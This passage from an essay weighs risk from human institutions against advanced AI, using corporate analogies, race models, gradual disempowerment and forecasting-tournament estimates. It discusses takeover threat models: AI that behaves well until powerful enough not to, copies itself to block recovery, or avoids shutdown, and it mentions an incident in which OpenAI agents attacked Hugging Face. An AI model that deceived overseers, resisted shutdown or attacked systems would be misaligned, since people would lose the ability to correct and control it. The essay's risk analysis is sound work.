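People may also get only one chance to make advanced AI safe. Engineers usually make technology safe by learning from its failures, as they did with aircraft. Swoboda and colleagues argue that this would probably not be possible with a superintelligent AI, because the first serious failure could remove people's power to correct it. Carlsmith is less pessimistic, and expects that if AI's abilities grow gradually, people will contain a series of smaller failures and learn from them. The incidents of 2026 fit that pattern. The danger is greater if progress speeds up sharply because AI has begun to do much of the research, or if systems behave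 well only until they are powerful enough that they no longer have to. In those cases, people might learn little from the small failures about how to prevent a large one.

Finally, AI could prevent recovery. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, nothing would actively stop the survivors from rebuilding, and they would have centuries to do it. Human tyrants do try to suppress people, but they grow old, quarrel with their heirs and depend on soldiers who may change sides. An AI system doesn't age, can copy itself, and might one day not need soldiers. This is the clearest difference from the dangers that human institutions already pose, and it explains why someone who cares most about the distant future can consider AI the larger threat even if they think nuclear war is more likely. However, it only affects how much humanity would lose if AI took over, and is no reason to think a takeover more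 likely.

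## Whether the two threats can be separated

Some people refuse to rank human institutions against advanced AI because they think it is a false choice. One group argues that corporations, markets and states are misaligned systems that have posed the danger people fear from AI for centuries. Another argues that because people decide whether to build AI and what to do with it, any catastrophe it caused would be a human failure. If either group is right, the two are the same threat and can't be ranked against each other.

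### Corporations as slow AI

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), made an early version of the first argument in the 1950s. He called government bureaus, large laboratories, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood", and thought that handing decisions to them could be as dangerous as handing them to machines of metal.

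In *Dude you broke the Future*, a December 2017 talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, the novelist Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, when Britain began letting anyone register a company for a fee. Each company has an overt goal, such as making cars or selling life insurance, and an implicit goal of bringing in revenue. A company that brings in too little goes bust or is absorbed by a bigger one. Usually the overt goal serves the implicit one, but managers sometimes find it easier to change the company's surroundings, including the law, so that the money keeps coming regardless. Stross compared this with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns all the metal in the solar system into them.

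Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a short blog post, argues that for a long time the easiest way to make a profit was to invent and sell things that improved people's lives, so pursuing profit looked like pursuing human welfare. Once companies were powerful enough, they could profit by reshaping politics and the planet instead. The simulated agent that collected keys instead of opening chests also pursued a goal that had only looked like the intended one.

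*Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) calls an AI misaligned whenever it acts on a reward that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned, and compares the problem to employment contracts. No contract can list everything an employee must not do, so the law and social norms fill the gaps. On this view, AI will need a similar way to penalize acts that a community considers wrong. Companies have an advantage over AI because they hire people who already know the norms.

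The best-known version came from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), he used Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the whole Earth in strawberry fields. Such a machine would be more intelligent than any human, yet it would never stop to consider whether its plan was a good idea, as almost every adult has done. Chiang called this ability insight and argued that corporations lack it too. The people in charge presumably have it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He concluded that technology billionaires imagine superintelligence as ruthless because they model it on their own companies, "a devil in their own image". He accepted that their fear was probably sincere, but he was more worried about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

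Others extend the comparison beyond companies. In 2023 the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compared language models with shoggoths, shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebel against their makers. In *Shoggoths amongst us*, a longer version of their essay, Farrell (2023) says that markets, bureaucracies and even democracies are shoggoths too, because each handles more information than any one mind could. A maker of car batteries needs to know the price of lithium but not how miners extract it, because the price sums up what thousands of strangers know. But people are also at the mercy of these systems, which nobody fully understands and which cannot care whom they harm. Shalizi had argued in 2012 that the "Singularity", the point at which machines are supposed to outgrow human understanding, began with the industrial revolution.

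Unlike Stross, Farrell denies that markets or language models are intelligent or can make choices, and he infers that machine learning won't rise up against people, just as markets haven't. That was a reasonable description of the chatbots of July 2023, but it fits less well now that companies sell agents that make plans and spend hours carrying them out.

### Scott Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in a 2018 Slate Star Codex post, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepted much of Chiang's analogy. Evolution favours whatever reproduces, capitalism favours whatever makes money and politics favours whatever wins elections, and he thought a superintelligent AI might be another process that pursues a single thing. He argued that everyone at Facebook knows people value offline friendships, but that the company has little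 incentive to act on this.

Alexander objected to what Chiang inferred from this. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes from this that engineers will never build one. He also rejected the claim that billionaires were projecting their own character onto machines. The worry about AI came from Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Hawking took it up before the billionaires did. Hollywood celebrities campaign about global warming, and some people in Hollywood behave badly, but neither fact is evidence about the climate.

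Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and used AI only to introduce the subject. Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017) complained that Chiang never settles whether AI is a problem. Chiang does make one direct argument that it isn't, which is that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that it could just as well mean a benevolent genie or a mathematician who only proves theorems. A commenter on Slate Star Codex replied that if superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, only a lack of imagination would make someone assume that most of them are safe. Alexander defeated Chiang's reasoning but gave no argument in his post that AI *is* dangerous, so he left the question open.

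The analogy may even count against Chiang. He finds it ironic that people hope to make AI friendly when society "failed to teach corporations a sense of ethics". If people could not teach ethics to organisations made up of people, they have less reason to expect success with machines.

### How far the analogy holds

Corporations differ from advanced AI most obviously in speed. American firms began selling leaded petrol in 1923, although doctors warned that it would poison people, and the last country to sell it stopped in 2021. Harm that slow gives people time for research, protest and new laws, even if ending the sale of leaded petrol took almost a century. Software can leave less time to respond, as in 2012, when a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Knight was a corporation too, so companies also become faster and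 harder to stop as they hand work to machines.

A company also can't do anything that its staff won't do. Employees leak documents, go on strike and resign, and Petrov and Arkhipov were both members of the Soviet armed forces. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of legal personality, rejects the analogy because corporations are groups of humans whose decisions can be traced to particular people. This dependence on people is the most important of the differences, but it offers limited comfort, because plenty of people have carried out terrible orders. It is also shrinking. Stross points out that companies relied entirely on people for their first century and a half, and now keep each employee only until software can do the job more efficiently.

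An AI system is also easier to copy than a company. To double in size, a company has to find, hire and train people, and large companies are hard to manage. Anyone with enough chips can start a thousand more copies of an AI system in minutes, each with the same skills and faults. Companies don't last long. According to Stross, the typical member of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, survived for 60 years in the 1950s and survives for less than 20 now, mainly because companies buy one another. Those that last get new managers with new ideas, while an AI system could in principle pass on its goals unchanged to every copy.

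Governments can fine a company, tax it, split it up or dissolve it. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that broke Standard Oil into 34 companies. Firms lobby hard against such measures, but they can't move their staff and factories out of every government's reach. Present AI systems are in one way easier to reform, since a developer can retrain or withdraw a model within weeks, while a company's culture may take a generation to change. This advantage lasts only while developers can find the fault and the system doesn't resist. Finding the fault is hard because, as Farrell notes, nobody can yet trace a language model's output through the billions of numbers inside it, whereas one can usually follow the paper trail behind a bureaucratic decision.

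*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, proposes making AI more like a corporation in this respect by letting AI systems own property through special companies called A-corps. Systems seeking resources would then have a legal and visible way to get them, and courts could seize a misaligned system's assets or dissolve its company. The paper concedes that this would not solve alignment by itself. It would give courts power over an AI that needed them to protect its money, but much less power over one that could hide its wealth or run copies of itself abroad.

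Corporations are therefore good evidence that a system can harm millions of people by pursuing the wrong goal, even if nobody inside it wishes them harm. They have existed for centuries without ending human control, but they were slow, they needed people, and governments could dissolve them. A powerful AI might lack all three weaknesses, so a misaligned one might be harder to survive. In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers counts corporations as intelligent agents under a textbook definition and still thinks the risk of an AI takeover is very small, but the record of corporations alone can't justify that confidence.

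Chiang later connected the two dangers. Schneier on Security's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023) quotes his prediction that it will always be possible to build AI that pursues shareholder value above everything else, and that most companies will prefer it to AI with principles. On this account, the corporations he had earlier compared to dangerous AI would also be its customers.

### The argument from human frailty

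If companies choose the dangerous product, perhaps the companies are to blame and the product is incidental. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed a formal argument from comments along these lines in the popular media. By human frailty they mean the ordinary limits of people's knowledge, reasoning and character, and the similar limits of organisations. Designers fail to foresee what a system will do, users trust it too much or use it to hurt others, and regulators give in to powerful interests. In slightly shortened form, the argument runs:

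1. AI can pose an existential risk only where there is human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce that risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore people can reduce the risk in this way (from 1 and 2).
4. People have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

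The conclusion is that there is little need to spend significant resources on such scenarios.

Few people would dispute the fourth premise, because carelessness and weak regulation cause harm with every technology. Swoboda and colleagues think the fifth is the weakest. To reduce the relevant frailties, people have to know which ones are relevant, and they may have to study takeover scenarios to find out. The argument also contains no reason why people can't work on both.

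They also doubt the first premise. Suppose that several research groups, each working carefully and unaware of the others, publish results that are harmless separately but dangerous together. It is not obvious whose frailty is to blame. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate was a frailty, but then every technological accident counts as human failure if one traces the decisions back far enough. The premise becomes true by definition and does not help anyone decide what to do.

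Their last objection is that people may be unable to overcome their frailties well enough or soon enough. Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award for work on the same technology, disagree so widely about how dangerous AI is that at least one of them must be badly wrong. If leading experts can be that wrong, a plan that relies on people becoming wiser looks optimistic.

The second premise is also weaker than it looks. Fires need oxygen, but cities protect against them with sprinklers, alarms and materials that don't burn, rather than by removing the oxygen. Similarly, every AI catastrophe might depend on human frailty, but the easiest protection might still be technical, such as a better way to check what goals a system has.

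The argument also doesn't support the view that human institutions are the larger threat, except by relabelling every AI catastrophe as a human failure. That relabelling settles the comparison before any evidence is considered, because nothing can then count as a threat from AI. One could just as easily do the opposite and attribute nuclear war to physics, since it requires warheads. A useful comparison requires asking what would have happened with the same people and no advanced AI, and with the same AI and better institutions.

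### Misuse

In 2025 the philosopher Michael Huemer made the narrower argument that the real danger is people using AI to do harm on purpose. A strength of this position is that some people already have terrible goals, whereas a misaligned AI would have to acquire one by accident.

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo expected the end of the world and tried to hasten it. It had plenty of money and several trained scientists. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but the strain was harmless and nobody fell ill. Two years later they released nerve gas on the city's underground and killed more than a dozen people. The sect wanted to kill on a vast scale but lacked the skill, which advanced AI might supply. In 2022 researchers took an AI system that designed medicines and changed its settings so that it looked for poisons. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000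 molecules, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than known nerve agents. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules, and much of the difficulty lies in making and spreading a weapon.

Richards and colleagues think a rogue superintelligence is unlikely to destroy humanity, but they accept that misuse of less capable systems could cause mass death. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) says the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever had it, and how much easier it would make creating dangerous technologies. In his view, people who find rogue AI implausible are therefore wrong to dismiss the existential risk. He also thinks much alignment research speeds up progress towards catastrophic abilities.

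None of this makes a rogue AI less likely. A system powerful enough to let a few people destroy civilisation would also be dangerous if it had goals of its own. Which danger is greater depends largely on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, AI will do what its owners ask, and the main problem will be bad owners. But good owners won't be enough to make AI safe if alignment is hard.

Misuse by governments may matter more than misuse by sects. Wiener feared that a small group would use the machines of his time to control everyone else, though he did not expect the machines themselves to seize power. A ruler whose machines did the work of soldiers, police and clerks would no longer depend on people who might refuse an order, and the permanent world dictatorship described earlier would become easier to imagine. Such a regime would require both the ruler's motive and the means provided by AI.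 The ruler and the AI would therefore each be a **joint cause**, a factor that is necessary for a catastrophe but cannot produce it alone.

### Can institutions manage the race?

*Why we can't align AI until we align ourselves*, a forum post, traces much of the risk to competition between companies. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had earlier turned this idea into a simple model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety, on a scale from 0 to 1:

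score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.7 and its rival has 0.6. If the rival takes no safety precautions, the leader can raise its safety level to just under 0.1 and still win, so the chance of disaster is about 90%. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could raise its safety level to almost 0.5, and the chance would fall to about 50%. In the full model, adding teams tends to increase the danger. So does more knowledge of rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has a reason to lower its safety level.

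The model is deliberately simplified. Real companies also lose customers and face lawsuits when their products fail, so safety also has commercial benefits. But Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards closely fit the model's logic. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

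The pauses at OpenAI later that year suggest the opposite, but they were short or partial. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "critical" level for hacking ability under its own safety rules. It began releasing the model two days later but limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. This can be seen as a responsible release or as evidence of how hard it is for a company to hold back its best product.

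On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to control its speed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that companies did not need to slow down together, though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay.

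At the White House on 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A few days earlier the United States and China had agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and to a continuing dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but neither agreement limits what anyone may build.

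If the companies mean what they say, their problem is partly one of trust, because each would slow down if it could be sure the others would too. Outside evaluators and auditors could help if they have full access and can publish bad news. Under the race model, it would be better for them to report on rivals' safety than on how close behind the rivals are.

Past efforts to control dangerous technologies have had mixed results. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting nuclear arsenals in 1972, 27 years after the first bomb. Countries agreed on the ozone treaty much faster. Only a few firms build the most advanced AI systems, just as only a few made ozone-depleting chemicals, but the AI firms have no harmless substitute to sell. So far, companies have stopped some of their own work after something went wrong, but nobody has made a competitor stop. This record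 is weak support for the claim that people can remove the AI risk by fixing human failings first, because the failure to coordinate rivals is one of those failings.

### Risk that builds up

In the examples so far, AI and institutions combine to cause harm at a particular moment, such as an attack or a reckless release, but they could also wear down human control together over decades. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two hypotheses in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The *decisive* hypothesis is that existential risk from AI would come from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society until another shock caused a collapse from which it couldn't recover.

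The smaller disruptions are problems that people usually class as AI ethics: systems nobody is accountable for, biased decisions, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and damage to political and economic stability. For example, misinformation might make people distrust health officials, and cyberattacks might make hospitals and power grids less reliable. Neither would end civilisation, but a severe pandemic could then do far more damage than it otherwise would, and a historian might record only the pandemic as the cause.

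Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total. If she is right, people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction are partly working on the same problem. Her hypothesis treats AI as a risk multiplier, so it has the same weakness as the similar claim about inequality. It describes how things could go wrong without showing how likely that is. Societies repair some damage as it occurs, and the claim that a bad collapse would be unrecoverable needs a separate argument, as it did for nuclear war.

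In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could slowly lose control without any collapse. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because of votes and laws, and partly because these systems need people, which gives people bargaining power. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on.

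AI could remove institutions' need for people one job at a time. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper and better AI gains customers, and its competitors have to follow. Once most tax comes from AI companies, a government loses less by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, which often treat their citizens badly because they don't depend on their citizens' work. These changes reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying and for media that make further automation seem natural, and governments that depend on those companies have little reason to object. People might eventually be unable to influence the systems that feed them, even if no AI ever disobeyed an order or tried to seize power.

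In the corporation analogy, the main safeguard is that institutions consist of people and need them, which is partly why companies and states have been tolerable. If AI lets institutions do without people, that safeguard is gone. It then makes little sense to ask whether the institutions or the AI did the damage, because competitive institutions without AI would still depend on people, and less competitive institutions with AI might leave people in charge.

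Critics can reply that people would own the AI companies and could live on the profits, and that loyal AI advisers would help ordinary voters protect their interests. Voters could also tax the companies heavily while they still had the power to do so. These are real defences, but ownership protects only people who own something, and only while governments respect their property. Oil states also vary more than the comparison suggests. Norway had a strong democracy before it found oil and has kept it, which is a reason to expect the outcome to depend on how good a country's institutions are when the change begins. Because the process is slow, people would have many chances to notice it, though each step might look like a small gain in convenience.

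### Counting joint causes

When AI and institutions share responsibility for a catastrophe, the ranking can depend on how the shared cases are counted. In an invented example, there are 100 equally likely futures. In 4 of them, institutions cause a catastrophe without AI, such as a nuclear war that starts the way one might have in 1962. In 2, AI causes a catastrophe even though the institutions around it did everything anyone could reasonably ask. In another 6, the catastrophe requires both, as when a company in a race releases a system it hasn't tested properly. In the other 88, there is no catastrophe.

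Institutions are involved in 10 of these catastrophes and AI in 8. Only 12 futures fail, but these counts add up to 18 because they include the 6 joint cases twice. Making the two threats' shares add up to 12 requires dividing the joint cases between them, which can be done in several ways.

| Treatment of the 6 joint cases | Institutions | AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them under both | 10 | 8 | 18 |
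| Give half to each | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Give them all to institutions | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Give them all to AI | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Institutions are the larger threat in the first three rows, and AI is the larger threat in the last. If *s* is the share of the joint cases that goes to institutions, institutions get 4 + 6*s* and AI gets 8 − 6*s*. The two are equal when *s* is one third. Anyone who assigns institutions less than a third of the blame for a reckless release will therefore rank AI first, so two people can agree about everything that happens in all 100 futures and still rank the threats differently.

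Counting the joint cases under both threats avoids the argument about blame. It also shows how many catastrophes removing each threat would prevent, because a joint case, by definition, would not have happened without both causes. Perfect institutions would prevent 10 of the 12 catastrophes, and perfectly safe AI would prevent 8. The 6 joint cases add equally to both totals, so the ranking depends only on the cases in which one threat acts alone, 4 for institutions and 2 for AI. The benefits of the two remedies can't be added together, because both include the joint cases. Once institutions were perfect, making AI safe would prevent only 2 more catastrophes.

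The priority also depends on how many catastrophes each effort could prevent, since neither could prevent them all. If reformers could prevent only a tenth of the 10 catastrophes that involve institutions, and researchers could prevent half of the 8 that involve AI, reformers would prevent 1 and researchers would prevent 4. AI would then deserve the extra effort even though institutions were involved in more of the catastrophes.

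Researchers rarely say how their estimates treat catastrophes that involve both threats, but some estimates clearly include them. The second premise of Carlsmith's 5% estimate of AI risk is that people will have strong incentives to build and use dangerous systems, so much of that 5% comes from futures in which competition and carelessness also play a part. Similarly, one researcher could count a nuclear war that began with an AI system's false warning as nuclear risk, while another could count it as AI risk. Adding their estimates would count that war twice, and comparing them would include it on both sides of the comparison.

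## What forecasters estimate for each risk

Estimates are easiest to compare when the same people have answered the same questions about each threat. The largest attempt at this is still the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament. It had no question about human institutions as a whole, so this section uses nuclear war as a proxy for them. Participants made their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

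### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and the rest worked on nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then compared reasons online, first in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams. In the fourth and final stage, each team read another team's arguments. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise, and treats the results as the best available estimates of biological risk.

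Forecasting tournaments normally pay people once events have shown who was right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal from early 2022, explains that this works badly for existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. It also can't reward a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would survive to be paid. For dates after 2030, the organisers used **reciprocal scoring**. Each participant gave a forecast and also guessed what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the best guessers earned bonuses. Someone who puts a risk at 1% might guess that superforecasters will say 0.5% and experts 4%. If the actual answers are 0.4% and 3%, that person scores well, whatever the true risk is.

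The method asks people to predict the careful judgement of others, in the hope that they will think carefully themselves. But it also rewards them for just knowing what their colleagues believe.

### Where the ranking reverses

The table gives the median estimates for 2100. The specialists are nuclear experts in the first row, AI experts in the second and all the experts in the third. Catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

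| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, specialists | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Their median estimates are consistent with Buterin's view on extinction and, on catastrophe, with the view of the man who worried about a third world war.

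Dividing the extinction estimate for each risk by its catastrophe estimate shows why the order changes. By the superforecasters' estimates, about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 18% of AI catastrophes. This calculation is rough, because the person with the median estimate for catastrophe may not be the one with the median estimate for extinction. But the difference fits the physics of nuclear winter, which would probably leave survivors in places like Australia, whereas a hostile AI might go looking for them.

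The specialists put AI first on both measures, though the estimate for each risk comes from people who had chosen to study it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* adds that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and disease. A person's estimates therefore seem to depend partly on how fragile they think the world is in general, which is a reason to trust the order of the estimates more than their size.

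The superforecasters rated other causes lower, giving engineered diseases a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe and natural ones 1%, and thought extinction from either very unlikely. The organisers asked about both kinds of disease only in a survey afterwards, because funders worried that open discussion would spread dangerous ideas. The organisers did not ask separately about catastrophe from climate change. The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction from each named cause add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Medians don't have to add up, but the difference could include dangers nobody asked about.

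### Nearer dates and faster AI

The superforecasters' ranking also depends on the date, as figures published by Hadshar with the institute show.

| By | Nuclear catastrophe | AI catastrophe | Nuclear extinction | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| 2050 | 1.83% | 0.73% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 2100 | 4% | 2.13% | 0.074% | 0.38% |

Up to 2030, the forecasters considered nuclear weapons the larger threat, 50 times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe and 10 times as likely to cause extinction. By 2050, they considered AI the more likely cause of extinction, but they rated nuclear weapons the more likely cause of catastrophe at every date. Nuclear war could happen any day, while most of the forecasters thought very powerful AI was decades away. They gave only a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI)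 existed.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or that transformed the economy just as much. Under this assumption, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among AI specialists. The sceptical superforecasters' original estimate therefore partly reflected an expectation that AI would develop slowly, and anyone who expects AGI sooner than they did would have reason to estimate a higher risk.

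The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert forecast AGI for 2050 and the median superforecaster for 2047, assuming it arrives this century. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth in every mainly non-physical job.

### Why the two groups stayed apart

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in four months of argument about AI, neither side materially changed the other's views, despite rewards for persuasive arguments. One participant blamed the format, saying that replies often took more than a week and that the details of the question had faded by then.

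The groups also differed from the start. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find where effort does the most good, and it has long treated AI as a leading danger. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to take talk of extinction seriously. These differences could well have inflated the experts' estimates for AI. They explain less about nuclear war, where the nuclear experts' figure was seven times the superforecasters', because effective altruists tend to consider nuclear war an unlikely cause of extinction.

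Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted other forecasters' estimates, seem to support the optimists. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, far below the 3% for AI experts as a whole, but that fifth was only five people. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have talked to one another for years. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. People with high scores also gave lower estimates for every source of risk, so their scores are a stronger reason to lower all the figures than to change how the risks rank.

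In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed.

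The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would conclude that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the record of intelligent species driving out less intelligent ones. The worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450.

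### What the forecasters got wrong by 2025

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 7% to 20% chance of the results it achieved on three standard tests of language models, and AI experts had given it 21% to 44%. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had assigned a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

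The forecasters were too hopeful about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 600,000. The real figure was about 10,000. UNEP's best case for limiting warming requires removing 320 billion tonnes, so the forecasters overestimated progress on one of the remedies that human institutions are counting on.

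Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual was no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change or a continuation of trends. Such rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The median forecast of the whole group was clearly more accurate than the typical member's, which supports using medians in the tables above.

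The superforecasters' own answers about AGI give some support for raising their estimates of AI risk. But a high mathematics score is very different from a catastrophe, and people who expect misaligned goals to be rare or easy to correct could have been entirely wrong about the test scores and still be right about the danger. The institute found no significant link between accuracy on the 38 questions and views on long-run risk, so the early results give no reason to believe either the worried participants or the relaxed ones.

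### The 2026 survey

The institute now also surveys the same group of people regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's 339 experts, who were chosen from industry, academia and elsewhere. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, these experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance of a global catastrophe, by the same definition, from AI and from any cause. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the results.

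The experts answered for two scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's estimate | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
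| AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 | About 30% | 67% |

This is the newest comparison on equal terms, and the ranking again depends on an assumption. If AI advances slowly, the estimated risk from all other causes together is larger than the risk from AI, but if AI advances rapidly, its risk is twice theirs. The other causes include asteroids, natural diseases and war, so the risk from human institutions acting without AI must be smaller than the total for those causes.

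With rapid progress, the median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, which leaves about 5% for everything other than AI. With slow progress, 2% is about 30% of the total, so the total is close to 7% and the remainder is again about 5%. Medians don't subtract exactly, but the experts seem to think the other dangers are much the same size in both worlds. If *w* is the probability of rapid progress and slow progress is the only alternative, the risk from AI is

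2% × (1 − *w*) + 10% × *w* = 2% + 8% × *w*

This equals 5% when *w* is three-eighths, or about 38%. On these figures, a person who thinks rapid progress is more likely than that should rank AI above all other causes of global catastrophe combined. The calculation leaves out the moderate progress that many people expect, and it uses only experts' answers.

In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about that probability indirectly, by having panellists predict which description of AI progress their colleagues would later choose. It first reported the answers as the chances that each description would prove true, but corrected the report after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

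The panel also disagreed about how to treat joint causes. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated nuclear war and pandemics as substantial dangers in their own right.

The survey also covered smaller disasters. The median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. So the superforecasters, who were the sceptics about extinction in 2022, now think such an event is at least as likely as the experts do, but they doubt how far an AI disaster would spread.

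Some of the damage might be political. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the experts gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by 2040. This could happen without any deaths, and it would be a failure of institutions as well as an effect of AI.

The survey closed about a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Some panellists may have raised their estimates since then, while others may have been reassured because people regained control and OpenAI paused some of its training.

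### A much lower bar

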